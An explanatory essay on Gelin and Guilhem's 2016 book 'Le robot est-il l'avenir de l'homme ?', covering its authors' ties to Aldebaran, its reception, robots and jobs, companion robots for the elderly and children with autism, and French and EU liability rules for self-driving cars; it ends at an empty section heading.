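# "Le robot est-il l'avenir de l'homme ?" by Rodolphe Gelin and Olivier Guilhem: its arguments, its reception and how they have aged

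## The book, its authors and its reception in France

*Le robot est-il l'avenir de l'homme ?* ("Is the Robot the Future of Man?", 2016) is a short French book about robots for general readers. It discusses what a robot is, how intelligent robots are or could become, how they may affect jobs and relations between people, and how the law should treat them. Rodolphe Gelin, a robotics engineer, and Olivier Guilhem, a lawyer, wrote it while working for the French firm that made the humanoid robots Nao and Pepper. Gelin was the firm's chief scientist and Guilhem its head of legal affairs.

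The book came out in August 2016 as a 157-page pocket paperback, number 51 in the series "Place au débat" (roughly, "make way for debate"). Its publisher, La Documentation française, belongs to the French state. DILA, the government directorate that runs the label, dates it to 1945 in *Comprendre le fonctionnement des institutions et l'évolution des politiques publiques* and gives its mission as informing citizens about public policy. The back cover of a later volume, Haëntjens's *Villes et climat* (2023), describes the series as offering a clear synthesis by the best specialists, international comparisons, and all the arguments a reader needs to form an opinion.

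The publisher begins the back cover of Gelin and Guilhem's book with the old human dream of creating a being in our own image. It then announces that robots are about to take a prominent place in our lives, giving as examples help for old people, guided tours in museums and self-driving cars. It asks whether robots will be the gravediggers of our social relations or of full employment, whether their intelligence can still progress, and whether the law should make more room for them. The publisher does not ask whether the robots will in fact arrive, and takes that as more or less settled.

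The book's full text does not seem to be openly available online, so anyone without a copy depends on that blurb and on one long review, *Rodolphe Gelin, Olivier Guilhem, Le robot est-il l'avenir de l'homme ?*. Cécile Dolbeau-Bandin, a communication researcher at the University of Caen, published the review in the journal *Quaderni* in February 2018. Her six-page review covers the book chapter by chapter and includes ten short quotations with page numbers.

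Those ten quotations are the best evidence of the book's own words. The paraphrase around them is less reliable because some of it closely matches an earlier text. Fresnel (2017), *Le robot, ami de l'homme ?*, is a listener's account of a parish lecture that Gelin gave in January 2017 with a Nao robot at his side. Two of its sentences, one on how the programming of robots has changed since the days of logical algorithms and one on how a humanoid differs from an industrial robot, appear almost word for word in the *Quaderni* review a year later. Both writers may have been echoing the book or phrases that Gelin used often, or Dolbeau-Bandin may have read Fresnel. A third sentence, on robots learning by imitation and association, appears again in Dolbeau-Bandin's review of a different book, *Laurence Devillers, Des robots et des hommes, mythes, fantasmes et réalité* (2018). The paraphrase is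 therefore a good guide to what each chapter covers, but not to exactly what Gelin and Guilhem claimed. This matters most for the chapters on the history of robots and on their intelligence, for which there is only paraphrase, since none of the ten quotations falls between page 8 and page 77.

### The authors and their employer

Gelin, born in 1965, trained as an engineer at the École des Ponts et Chaussées and then took a postgraduate degree in artificial intelligence at the University of Paris VI, according to a biographical note from Goldsmiths. He spent about twenty years at the CEA, the French atomic energy commission. He worked there on the control of mobile robots for industry and medical rehabilitation, according to *Rodolphe Gelin*, a profile in the French AI magazine ActuIA.

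Around the turn of 2009, Gelin moved to Aldebaran, the Paris company behind Nao, to run its joint projects with universities and other firms. The largest was Romeo, a human-sized humanoid meant to assist elderly people. The introduction to The Disruptory's *An Interview with Aldebaran Chief Scientific Officer Rodolphe Gelin* (2016) gives figures of €10 million and twelve partners for Romeo's first phase, and €20 million for the second, which began in 2013. Gelin joined the company's board at the end of 2015 and left in 2019 for the carmaker Renault. There, according to UPES's *Rodolphe Gelin*, he specialised in deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) for autonomous and connected vehicles. Self-driving cars are also one of the subjects of his book with Guilhem.

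Less is publicly known about Guilhem. He ran legal affairs at Aldebaran and kept the post when the firm became SoftBank Robotics. In April 2016, a few months before the book appeared, he took Pepper to Florida to demonstrate the robot and discuss the legal questions it raises. The University of Miami School of Law announced the event in *Legal and Ethical Implications for Robots in our Life* (2016). Three years later he wrote one of the two prefaces to *IA, robots et droit* (Bensoussan and Bensoussan, 2019), a law book of more than 600 pages. Bruno Maisonnier, Aldebaran's founder, wrote the other.

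That second preface links Guilhem to a French campaign for robot law, though he may not have been part of it. The law firm of that book's senior author, Alain Bensoussan, had set up an association to call for a legal framework specific to robotics (Alain Bensoussan Avocats, 2015). According to the law article *Les robots-androïdes, de quels droits fondamentaux ?*, Bensoussan went further and wanted the law to recognise a "robot personality". Gelin and Guilhem took a more conventional position in 2016. According to Dolbeau-Bandin, they treat the robot as property, like a car or a computer. Gelin also had some contact with the lawyers. In November 2016 he sat on the jury in Toulouse for Guegan's (2016) doctoral thesis in law, *L'élévation des robots à la vie juridique* ("The elevation of robots to legal life").

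Both authors worked for a company that sold the machines they were assessing, so they had a commercial interest in how the public and the law received those machines. SoftBank, the Japanese telecommunications group, already held 80% of the company, Aldebaran, when it bought Maisonnier's stake and raised its holding to 95%, according to Gide, the law firm that advised Maisonnier on the sale. By early 2017 the company had sold more than 10,000 Nao robots, according to Fresnel's report of the lecture.

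Companion robots such as Pepper are meant to live with a person and offer help, conversation or presence. In the spring of 2016, Gelin told The Disruptory that the market for them was "not really established". He also said that people who met the robots worried at first, about unemployment or physical contact for instance, but calmed down once they saw how limited the technology was, and then asked for more intelligence. A company trying to sell such robots gains if readers fear them less and lawmakers regulate them lightly, so a book that argues for either is best read with that in mind.

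It would be wrong to dismiss the authors for it. They knew the weak points of these machines at first hand, and the book does apparently admit a good many of them. But a reader who picked it up in a state publisher's debate series might not have expected an insider's case. The summary on the back cover introduces Gelin and Guilhem only as two specialist authors, with no mention of their employer. (The cover may name it elsewhere; Haëntjens's volume, for one, has a separate line on its author's profession.)

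### Four capacities

Gelin and Guilhem begin by defining a robot. According to Dolbeau-Bandin's summary of the introduction, they distinguish robots from other machines by a combination of four capacities: versatility (the ability to do several kinds of task), interaction with people, autonomy in making decisions (explained in the review as adapting to a given situation) and the ability to learn. Other machines may have one or two of these, but the four together "make the robot unique" (p. 8). Gelin and Guilhem hold that the ethical, economic and social questions arise from this combination.

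Three machines show how the definition works. The examples are an illustration and do not come from Gelin and Guilhem.

A modern washing machine has sensors, a processor and a motor. It can weigh the laundry and adjust the water, so it has very little but some decision-making autonomy. But it does only one job, people interact with it through a few buttons, and it doesn't get better at washing with experience. Few people would call it a robot, and it doesn't meet the definition.

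An industrial arm is harder to classify. It is versatile, since the same arm can weld, paint or stack boxes when given a new tool and a new program. But the traditional kind works behind a fence, away from people, repeats a path that an engineer has set in advance, and doesn't learn from what it does. It therefore has only one of the four capacities, although everybody, including Gelin and Guilhem, calls it a robot.

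Pepper does far better, at least as described. The University of Miami School of Law announced a robot that recognises faces and emotions, moves about on its own, and adapts its behaviour to a person's mood and, over time, to that person's tastes and habits. Owners could download applications for dancing, games or other languages. The announcement covers all four capacities, but it reads rather like a brochure. Gelin and Guilhem seem to have been more sober. According to Dolbeau-Bandin, they concede in their first chapter that robots have trouble with vision, hearing and meaning.

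Learning was limited as well. The example at the parish lecture was Nao playing cup-and-ball, a game in which the player swings a ball on a string and tries to catch it. According to Fresnel, Nao fails a hundred times, succeeds on the hundred-and-first try and can then repeat the success indefinitely. This is real learning, since nobody has written out the winning movement beforehand, but the robot has to start again from the beginning if it changes position or place.

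The definition seems to describe what roboticists were aiming for in 2016 better than it classifies the machines that existed. Taken strictly, it would exclude most of the world's factory robots of the time, and it best fits the kind of machine the authors' employer was selling. None of the four capacities, as Dolbeau-Bandin lists them, requires a body, so a computer program could in principle have them all.

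### The six chapters

After the introduction, Gelin and Guilhem discuss artificial creatures in religion, myth and craft, from the Golem of Jewish legend to the mechanical duck of the eighteenth-century inventor Jacques de Vaucanson. They also discuss the Czech writer Karel Čapek, whom Dolbeau-Bandin credits with the word "robot" in 1920. The second chapter is about the intelligence of robots and how it differs from ours. The third covers the uses of industrial and service robots and the shapes that suit them. In the fourth, the authors divide schools of thought into lovers of technology, such as the transhumanists, who hope to overcome human suffering through science; its enemies, such as the neo-Luddites; and moderates. In the fifth, they compare common fears, including lost jobs, damaged relationships and misused personal data, with the current state of the technology. The last chapter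 is about the law, including the rules for drones and self-driving cars.

### The *Quaderni* review

Dolbeau-Bandin liked the book, mainly as an introduction that gives readers who wonder what place robots will have in Western societies a simple and complete overview, defines terms as they come up and includes plenty of examples. The reviewer also thanked Gelin and Guilhem for playing down the supposed superpower of robot intelligence, and concluded that humans are not in checkmate against the robot "(for the moment)".

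Dolbeau-Bandin discusses regulation in only one sentence of the review, taking Gelin and Guilhem to defend a measured approach in which rules would not limit robotics research. This is the reviewer's reading, not a quotation, so it is hard to say how openly the book makes the case. The reading is plausible, though. In the review's one quotation from the legal chapter (p. 139), Gelin and Guilhem call on manufacturers, sellers, buyers and users, but not lawmakers, to think together about their responsibilities. Gelin had also spent years raising money for the kind of research that such rules might slow down. Dolbeau-Bandin gives both authors' job titles in the first sentence of the review but, surprisingly, never raises their employment as a possible conflict of interest.

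Dolbeau-Bandin's main complaint is that Gelin and Guilhem say too little about how science fiction, in Western novels and films, has shaped people's idea of robots, which will strongly influence whether they accept robots at all. The subject was close to the reviewer's own work. In the booklet *La culture des robots*, Dolbeau-Bandin traces artificial creatures through *Frankenstein*, *Pinocchio* and other nineteenth-century stories, and notes how often the creature escapes its maker.

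The complaint is partly fair. Gelin and Guilhem do discuss the Golem and Čapek, and in the fifth chapter they mention the "dramatic" imagery (p. 100) attached to robots. Gelin knew about the problem. The blurb of his previous book on the subject, *Le robot, meilleur ami de l'homme ?* (2015), describes an imagination fed, even force-fed, on science-fiction books, films and comics, which leads people to expect robots at least as intelligent as they are. He may have felt that he had already covered it.

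Gelin and Guilhem do disagree with Dolbeau-Bandin about the fear of robots, though. They expect it to fade once people are shown what robots can do today. Gelin's customers seemed to confirm this, although the evidence is an anecdote from the seller. But if the fear comes from stories, as Dolbeau-Bandin suspects, facts about today's robots may not reduce it, because the stories are about what robots will become.

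The review also regrets gaps on what users want, on personal data and on sex robots.

Little of the book's reception can be traced beyond *Quaderni*. There is no sign of a review in the national press, and there are no public sales figures. Fresnel's account of the lecture recommends the book at the end but does not discuss it. The French defence ministry's libraries hold a copy, catalogued under the psychology of robotics and under robots in society and in law. The publisher, La Documentation française, was satisfied enough to work with the pair again. *L'intelligence artificielle, avec ou contre nous ?* (Gelin and Guilhem, 2021) turned from robots to artificial intelligence, and in its January 2024 catalogue the publisher announced another title by them, thirty questions and answers on AI. That catalogue does not list the robot book, but it also omits everything else the collection published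 before 2022.

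## Factory robots and companion robots: jobs, care and attachment

Gelin and Guilhem answer the fear of lost jobs in their fifth chapter. According to Dolbeau-Bandin's brief summary, they reply that factories that bring in robots need staff with more and more programming skill. This describes the kind of workers factories need but doesn't establish how many they need.

In *La robotique* (2016), published three months after Gelin and Guilhem's book, the Toulouse roboticist Jean-Paul Laumond describes the same change. An operator used to program an industrial arm by moving it through the job by hand while the machine recorded the movement. With newer robots, a programmer specifies the task at a workstation and software works out the commands for each motor. This makes programming simpler but requires a qualified person. Laumond also says that low-skilled, repetitive jobs disappear and that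 jobs in maintenance and supervision replace them.

Whether enough new jobs appear is a separate question that a visit to a robotised factory can't answer. Two factories might each employ 100 workers to make the same car part. If the first buys robots, cuts its prices and wins orders from the second, it might grow to 110 workers, some of them programmers, while the second shrinks to 80. The first factory's manager could truthfully report that its workforce grew after the robots came, even though total employment at the two factories fell from 200 to 190. If lower prices had brought in many more orders overall, the total might have risen instead.

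### What happened in French factories

Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, looked for this effect in French manufacturing between 2010 and 2015, just before the book appeared. They identified 598 firms out of 55,390 that had bought industrial robots, using customs records, tax files, a ministry survey and robot suppliers' client lists. These were only about 1% of the firms, but they were large and accounted for 20% of manufacturing employment.

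Acemoglu and colleagues found that hours worked grew 10.9% more at firms that bought robots than at other firms in the same industry and area, after allowing for differences in initial size and productivity. But a rise of ten percentage points in robot adoption by a firm's competitors was associated with a 2.5% fall in its employment. The economists calculated that the average level of adoption in their sample was associated with a 3.2% fall in industry employment, combining a 0.7% gain from growth at the robot buyers with a 3.9% loss at their competitors.

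The figures weakly support Gelin and Guilhem's point about skills. Production workers' share of employment fell by 1.6 percentage points more at firms that bought robots than at firms that didn't, so the balance shifted further towards other staff. When Acemoglu and colleagues gave large firms more weight, the difference shrank to 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The figures also don't show how many of the other staff were programmers.

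The study is not an experiment, and firms that were going to grow anyway may be more likely to buy robots. The 3.2% figure also leaves out any jobs that higher productivity created in other industries. In Germany, for example, gains in business services offset the factory jobs lost to robots, according to the survey of earlier research in *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026). In the United States, by contrast, areas with more exposure to robots lost jobs and wages.

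Optimists in 2016 often pointed out that Germany had five times as many robots as France, relative to its size, and still kept more of its workers in industry. Laumond mentions the comparison but rightly doesn't rely on it. German industry differs from French industry in many other ways, and some of its success may have come at the expense of foreign competitors, as in the example of the two factories.

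So the book's reply is a reasonable description of factories that automate, but a weak answer to people who fear for their jobs, since many of them work outside those factories.

### Calvin at Renault

The same argument is still made today. Renault is testing Calvin, a walking humanoid robot it developed with the French firm Wandercraft, at its Douai factory, where the robot picks up tyres two at a time, a load of about thirty kilos. Renault already has 11,000 conventional industrial robots, each dedicated to a single task, whereas Calvin is supposed to switch between tasks. The carmaker plans to have about ten Calvins by the end of 2026 and 350 in French and Spanish factories by the end of 2027. Calvin still has problems with robustness and with keeping up with a real production line.

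Renault Group describes Calvin as a complement to humans, not a substitute. That is hard to accept for the task itself, because Calvin now lifts the tyres that a person used to lift. The company means that this person moves on to better work, which would be a gain because lifting tyres all day wears people out. Research on Italy, which *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* also cites, found fewer workplace accidents where firms adopted robots, especially among men in physically demanding jobs.

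But Renault gives no figures on how Calvin will affect the number of jobs. It argues that flexible, productive factories stay competitive and so preserve jobs. That may well be true at Renault, but the French results are a reason to look at jobs at other carmakers and their suppliers too.

### Office work is a different case

Gelin and Guilhem's reply concerns machines in factories. Laumond also considered services. He expected industrial employment to keep falling and service employment to grow, but he was not confident that the growth would offset the losses, because information technology was automating services too.

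That technology now includes generative AI, programs that produce text, images or code on request. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues examined how hiring of young people had changed in the most exposed occupations, where such programs can do or assist with most of the work. These include translation, journalism and financial analysis. According to the study's figures, as reported in Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 in the most exposed occupations were 28% lower in March 2026 than in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. In the least exposed occupations, they were down 7.5%.

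Departures from permanent jobs also fell by 23% among young people in exposed occupations, compared with 6% in the least exposed. This helps to explain why Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. Existing employees have mostly kept their jobs, but it has become harder to get hired. Payroll records to June 2026 show a similar gap in the United States, where employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs has fallen 19% behind employment in less exposed ones.

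AI may not have caused the whole gap. Hiring also fell in the least exposed occupations, so something else was reducing it, and may have reduced it more in office work. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, still calls the overall effect uncertain. The roughly 7,000 French firms that Genre and Parpais surveyed in early 2026 expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

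Gelin and Guilhem expected fears to ease as people got to know the technology, but in a 2025 survey that DG Trésor cites, 62% of French people thought AI put jobs at risk. It would be unfair to fault Gelin and Guilhem for not foreseeing ChatGPT.

### Why a robot might have a human shape

Calvin has a roughly human body because it has to work in places built for people. Gelin and Guilhem had defended that choice in their third chapter. As quoted by Dolbeau-Bandin, they say that a machine for one or two tasks "does not need to be a humanoid" (p. 78), but that an engineer who doesn't know in advance what people will use a machine for gives it a human form "to simplify" (p. 79).

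A humanoid robot could in principle use doors, stairs, shelves and tools without anyone rebuilding the house, because they already suit a human body. That is the sense in which the design is simple. The robot itself has a great many joints, and Dolbeau-Bandin concedes in a summary that its movements are stiff. The second argument for the humanoid shape is that it helps communication, since people know where to look when they talk to something with a head and can read its gestures.

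The first argument suits Calvin better than it suits Pepper. Pepper rolls on a wheeled base, so it cannot climb stairs, and its hands are made more for gesturing than lifting. It has few of the physical abilities that are supposed to justify a human shape. The case for giving it one therefore rests on the second argument, that a human shape makes a robot easier to talk to, and this depends on how well the robot can hold a conversation.

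The company didn't know what the robot was for, and this was also a business strategy. Gelin told The Disruptory in 2016 that a manufacturer can't imagine all the uses of its product, and that users and developers would invent the robot's role. He gave the good example of Nao's use in teaching children with autism, an idea that came from specialists rather than the company. But this approach also meant that the company was selling a general-purpose robot and hoping someone else would find a use for it.

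Dolbeau-Bandin's complaint that the book neglects users is strongest here. The reviewer asks whether people want a robot that exercises their minds or simply a reassuring presence. These would be different products, and perhaps neither would need physical arms. Gelin and Guilhem write that a robot's value lies partly in "the service it renders and to whom" (p. 83), which makes it more surprising that they say so little about what those people want.

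### Simulated feelings

According to Dolbeau-Bandin's review, the book's second chapter explains that a social robot can detect a person's emotions and respond with suitable words, expressions and gestures, but only simulates emotions of its own. As the simulation improves, people will come to believe that the robot returns their affection. The term "artificial empathy" describes this combination of a machine that simulates feeling and a user who projects feeling onto it. Dolbeau-Bandin credits the term and much of the related vocabulary to other writers, so it isn't clear how much of the analysis is Gelin and Guilhem's own.

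Laumond was much harsher about such talk. He called the idea that robots could have empathy one of the "impostures" of the day, along with the ravings of transhumanists and the posturing of neo-Luddites, and blamed the ambiguous attitude of some technology professionals for feeding all three. He did not name Aldebaran in that criticism. In the same article, he praised Nao and Pepper as proof of French skill in putting a complete robot together, but wondered about the market for personal robots.

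Laumond, Gelin and Guilhem agree that the robot feels nothing. But a company can admit this in a book and still sell a robot whose eyes, voice and nods suggest that it has feelings. An explanation around page 50 won't much help a customer who has seen the robot but hasn't read the book.

Researchers tested emotion-detecting versions of Nao and Pepper with about fifty residents of French care homes, whose average age was 85. The residents were curious and amused, and thought the robot could pick up some of their behaviour but did not understand them. This is reassuring, but none of them was under legal guardianship, and people whose judgement is already failing are the most likely to be confused about a robot.

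A 2026 experiment with Pepper points to a different difficulty. Le Fil Robotique's *Quand les robots humanoïdes expressifs manquent de naturel, ils inspirent la méfiance* (2026) describes the experiment, which Hasan Ayaz of Drexel University and three colleagues published in *Science Robotics*. Fifty adults talked and made decisions with Pepper over three sessions. Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact with some of them and kept still with the others. Pepper behaved well in the first two sessions, but in the third it interrupted, gave irrelevant answers and reasoned incoherently.

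The expressive Pepper influenced people's choices more than the motionless version did, as long as it made no mistakes. Once the mistakes began, its influence fell by more than half, a steeper drop than the motionless version's. Sensors on participants' foreheads, tracking oxygen in the brain, showed more activity in regions used to detect broken norms and work out what others intend. The researchers interpret this to mean that people treat a still robot's error as a malfunction but judge an expressive robot's error much as they would a person's.

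This is awkward for the argument that a human shape helps communication. The shape does help, but it also raises expectations that the robot then has to meet, and Gelin and Guilhem admitted that robots had trouble with hearing and with understanding meaning. They expected people to adapt to robots' particular signals as they got to know them better (p. 121). Three sessions are too few to rule that out, but they suggest that getting to know a robot can also go badly.

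### Children with autism and old people

The book's fifth chapter also discusses the accusation that robots will be the "gravedigger of social relations" (p. 105). The only counterexample in Dolbeau-Bandin's summary is educational robots, which could improve the behaviour and social skills of children with autism.

In his interview with The Disruptory, Gelin said that specialists had tested Nao successfully for this purpose. He didn't say how many children took part or what "successfully" meant. To support the book's claim, a child would have to do better with other people after working with Nao, and better than after the same hours with a therapist and no robot. A child's enjoyment and good performance during the session can't establish this, and neither can the manufacturer's enthusiasm.

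The company had even less evidence about robots for old people. In May 2016, three months before the book was published, Gelin told The Disruptory that his team was only about to start testing robots with elderly people, for several days at a time. The publisher's blurb lists helping old people among robots' future roles, but Dolbeau-Bandin reports no specific claim from the book on the subject.

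He had already heard a serious objection from the sociologist Gérard Dubey, who had worked on a French project (2007–2011) to design a home robot for people with Alzheimer's disease and other cognitive problems. The robot was to give them mental exercises and let carers check on them remotely. Dubey presented his doubts at a debate in Paris in May 2012 and published them in *Les défis anthropologiques de la robotique personnelle* (2013).

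Many of the robot's intended users did not want it. One said you would have to be really ill to use it, or badly short of friends or family. Another found it interesting but said it was for the end of life. Dubey concluded that they rejected the robot because they saw in it an image of their own future decline, not because it was new.

Dubey also worried that a robot moving about the house could disrupt the familiar rooms and daily routines that people with Alzheimer's rely on to make up for what they forget. They also rely on other people's expectations of them, since memory loss goes together with the feeling that nobody is waiting for you any more. Yet in most of the situations the designers had imagined, the patient was alone with the robot. Dubey called this a "social desert" and traced it to industrial robotics, where engineers design machines for places without people.

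In 2012, Gelin compared household robots to the walking stick, which began as an elegant accessory and only later became an aid for people who had trouble walking. He argued that if people took up robots while they were still fit, for fun or convenience, a robot in the house would not be a sign that its owner was in decline.

It's a clever answer, and it deals with the first objection fairly well, since someone who has had a robot for twenty years won't see it as a sign of the end. It might also ease the second, because the robot would by then be part of the routine. But it doesn't address the social desert. A walking stick helps its owner get out and see people, and nobody visits their mother less because she has one. A robot that talks to her and checks whether she has fallen could give her family a reason to come less often. That would depend on the family and the care system, which is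 why Dubey wanted designers to start from whatever keeps patients socially active.

### Data and sex robots

Dolbeau-Bandin's other two complaints also concern life at home. The first is that Gelin and Guilhem say too little about household robots that collect personal data without their owners' knowledge, as robot vacuum cleaners can. Gelin and Guilhem did predict that robots would serve companies such as Amazon that want to know us better, "to sell us the right product at the right moment" (p. 77). But their employer was selling a robot that watches people's faces for signs of sadness, and such a robot gathers more intimate information than a vacuum cleaner does.

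The reviewer's second complaint is that the book leaves out sex robots. The reviewer asks how machines designed mostly by men, on a pornographic model of women's bodies, would affect relations between men and women. The omission is strange in a discussion of whether people will believe that a machine loves them back, though the book is short and a firm with robots in schools had obvious reasons to avoid the topic.

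### The end of Aldebaran

The comparison with the walking stick also depended on many healthy people being willing to buy a robot, which did not happen. The trials of Pepper that Gelin mentioned in 2016 were in Carrefour supermarkets and railway stations, not in homes. SoftBank halted production of Pepper in 2020 and sold its French robotics business to a German company, United Robotics Group, in 2022. The business took back the name Aldebaran, but a French court put it into liquidation in June 2025. A Chinese company, Maxvision, bought its main assets the following month.

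People who want artificial company have mostly turned to chatbots, which run on a phone and have no body. Laumond defines a robot as a machine that moves under the control of a computer, which excludes chatbots. But users can still project feelings onto them, even without the human shape that took Aldebaran so much engineering.

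## Self-driving cars and who answers for a robot's harm

Self-driving cars are a good test of what Gelin and Guilhem say about responsibility in their last chapter, because a car can kill someone, while a companion robot like Pepper is unlikely to injure anyone badly.

Gelin and Guilhem start from the view that a robot is property. A computer program directs its movements using information from its sensors, so its acts have a human origin and, in Dolbeau-Bandin's summary, the robot cannot be responsible for an accident. Responsibility therefore falls on people, which is why they call for makers, sellers, buyers and users to think together (p. 139).

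A robot is indeed property in French law and can't owe anyone damages, but this has little to do with the human origin of its acts. If a dog bites a visitor, French law makes the owner pay, even if the dog had escaped. Nobody programmed the dog, but the owner is liable because the law puts the risk of keeping an animal on its keeper. Legislators could treat robots the same way, whatever the origin of their behaviour.

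Tracing the harm to humans does not settle which of them should pay. One company may build a self-driving car, another may write its software and a third may maintain the road, while the owner ignores a warning light. Asking them all to think together is sensible, but an injured pedestrian needs to know who owes compensation.

### Drones and trial cars

Gelin and Guilhem discuss two kinds of robot that already had their own rules, including drones. The first French rules for civilian drones were ministerial orders of April 2012, which set conditions for flying unmanned aircraft and for the skills of their operators. New orders had replaced them by January 2016, some months before the book came out. Somebody on the ground usually steers a drone, as Nevejans (2016) pointed out in *Règles européennes de droit civil en robotique*. This makes drones an easy case for the book's argument, because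 the flight then obviously has a human origin.

Self-driving cars are a harder case. The energy transition law of 17 August 2015 opened the way to trials of vehicles that take over some or all of the driving. Article 37 authorised the government to set the conditions by ordinance, a text with the force of law that the government issues with Parliament's permission. The ordinance could include, "where appropriate, a suitable liability regime". Parliament accepted that the ordinary rules might not fit such cars, but left open what should replace them. The government issued the ordinance on 3 August 2016, the month the book was published.

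### Should a robot be a legal person?

French politicians had already heard most of the arguments in December 2015, when Parliament's office for assessing science and technology held a public hearing on robots and the law. Le Déaut and Sido (2016) published the transcript in *Les robots et la loi*.

Sophie Touhadian-Giely, a lawyer at the car-parts maker Valeo, described a contradiction in the rules for cars. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic required a driver to control the vehicle at all times. An amendment due in April 2016 would permit automated systems that the driver could switch off, but the driver would still have to remain in control. A driver could therefore hand over all the driving and still be fully responsible for it. Touhadian-Giely thought that responsibility should move to the system along with the driving. Thierry Daubs, a law lecturer, wanted the vehicle's operator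 to be responsible when the passenger does no driving, arguing that otherwise nobody would buy the car.

Renaud Champion, who spoke for the robotics industry, raised the more radical possibility that the law could treat robots somewhat like companies, which have legal personality, meaning that they can hold rights and duties. He was preparing a white paper on robot law with Alain Bensoussan, the lawyer who wanted a "robot personality". Champion was cautious about the idea and warned that no existing system was really autonomous.

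The idea soon reached the European Parliament. A draft resolution of May 2016 asked the European Commission to study creating a status of "electronic persons" for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, with rights and duties, including the duty to repair any damage they caused. The resolution that Parliament adopted on 16 February 2017 kept this status as a long-term option, among several others. The resolution was not binding, and the Commission never proposed such a status.

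The proposal has a precedent in companies, which aren't conscious but can own money, sign contracts and owe damages because legislators found that arrangement useful. A robot with a similar status could have its own fund or insurance policy, and people it harmed could claim from that without first working out which programmer, supplier or owner had caused the behaviour. This would help most with robots that learn, which may do harm even though nobody has made an identifiable mistake. Nevejans, a French law lecturer who opposed robot personality, accepted that such cases could strain the existing rules.

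In a study commissioned by the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, Nevejans argued against legal personality for robots by comparing them with companies, which can act in law only because people act for them. If people also act for a robot, electronic personality is a complicated way of holding those people responsible. If nobody does, the law would have to treat a machine without will or consciousness as an actor in its own right. She also argued that insurance, perhaps with a compensation fund, would do more for victims.

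She added that robots with rights might ask for holidays or wages. This is the weakest part of her case, since legislators could create a legal status that carries only a duty to pay damages, and companies already have legal personality without a right to holidays.

Nevejans's point about insurance is much stronger. A robot has no money unless someone gives it some, so lawmakers would still have to decide whether the maker, the owner or the user should fund it. They could simply require that person to buy insurance instead. Legal personality could leave victims worse off if it let a manufacturer put a small sum in the robot's name and owe nothing more. Gelin and Guilhem were right to treat the robot as property, although Nevejans gives better reasons.

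### A pedestrian is hit

Suppose a car is driving itself through a town at dusk while its owner sits behind the wheel. It fails to recognise a pedestrian on a crossing and hits her, breaking her leg. Three weeks earlier, the carmaker had sent out a software update that made the car worse at detecting people in dark clothes.

In 2016, a car driving itself would have been a trial car or one whose owner was misusing a driver-assistance system. The car industry ranks automation on a five-level scale, and the driver stops watching at level three. Touhadian-Giely told the hearing that no car at level three or above could get approval for the road.

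The pedestrian would still have been paid fairly easily. The French road-accident law of 5 July 1985 (the loi Badinter) makes the insurer of any vehicle involved in an accident compensate the victim. Stéphane Pénet, of the French insurers' federation, told Le Déaut and Sido's hearing that it makes no difference whether the person in the car is driving, reading a newspaper or watching television. The pedestrian has to show that the car was involved and that the accident caused her injuries, but she does not have to prove a fault or a defect. Her own carelessness matters, broadly, only if it was inexcusable and the sole cause of the accident.

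The insurer could then try to recover its money from whoever was to blame. Pénet's candidates included the makers of the car's automatic systems and the operator of the road. The insurer's main claim against the carmaker would be under the law on defective products, which derives from a European directive also dating from 1985. The claimant has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. That would be difficult here because the technical evidence is on the carmaker's computers, and the carmaker could reply that the car had no defect when it left the factory, since the update came later.

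Prosecutors in 2016 would have looked first at the person behind the wheel, who had to remain in control, but the maker could also be prosecuted. Nevejans (2017), in *Comment protéger l'homme face aux robots ?*, notes that French courts can convict the maker of a dangerous machine of unintentionally injuring a worker. Prosecutors might have tried similar reasoning with a car, but they would have had to prove that the maker was at fault.

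### The same accident in December 2026

A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car still claims from the car's insurer under the loi Badinter, and has no more to prove than in 2016. Pénet predicted that existing law would be adequate, and it largely has been for victims of road accidents.

The criminal rules have changed more. Under an ordinance of 14 April 2021, which has applied since September 2022, the driver is not criminally responsible for the manoeuvres of an approved automated system while it is in control and being used properly. The driver must stay ready to take over when the system signals, and becomes responsible again after failing to do so. While the system is driving, prosecutors can charge the carmaker with unintentional killing or injury if they can prove it was at fault. So the owner in the example is probably safe from prosecution if the car gave no warning, and investigators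 would look instead at how the carmaker tested its update.

The rules for suing the carmaker are about to change too. The European Union adopted a new product liability directive, 2024/2853, in October 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive covers software as well as physical goods. Kowalski (2026), in *Rapport sur le projet de transposition en droit français*, a report for the Paris Bar, explains how it helps claimants with evidence:

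- A judge can order the carmaker to hand over relevant evidence, such as driving logs, if the claim is plausible enough. If the carmaker refuses, the judge presumes that the car was defective.
- The judge also presumes a defect if the car broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- Once there is a defect, the judge presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
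- If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the judge can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows they are likely.

A car that drives into someone on a crossing has arguably malfunctioned in an obvious way, so the claimant might not need to understand the software. The carmaker can try to rebut these presumptions. In 2015, Pénet asked for a black box in every self-driving car, open to all parties. The right to evidence partly meets that request, but it helps only if the car recorded something useful.

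However, these rules would not yet apply to the accident in the example. According to *Responsabilité du fait des produits défectueux* (2024), the European Parliament's summary, they cover products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. A car sold in 2025 generally stays under the old rules, even if it hits someone in 2030. A large enough update might count as a new product, though lawyers will presumably dispute the threshold.

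France also seems likely to miss the deadline. The justice ministry sent a draft to the Paris Bar in January 2026. Kowalski found that it left out medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of private data, both of which the directive covers, and did not deal explicitly with the makers of software components. There is no sign that France had adopted a law by early December. On 25 November the government presented a bill to bring French law into line with EU law in several fields, including consumer affairs, according to the Élysée's *Compte rendu du Conseil des ministres du 25 novembre 2026* (2026). Product liability is not in the bill's title, and Parliament could hardly pass the bill in two weeks. Until France adopts a law, victims generally can't invoke the directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret existing French law in line with it as far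 as they can.

### Behaviour that changes after the sale

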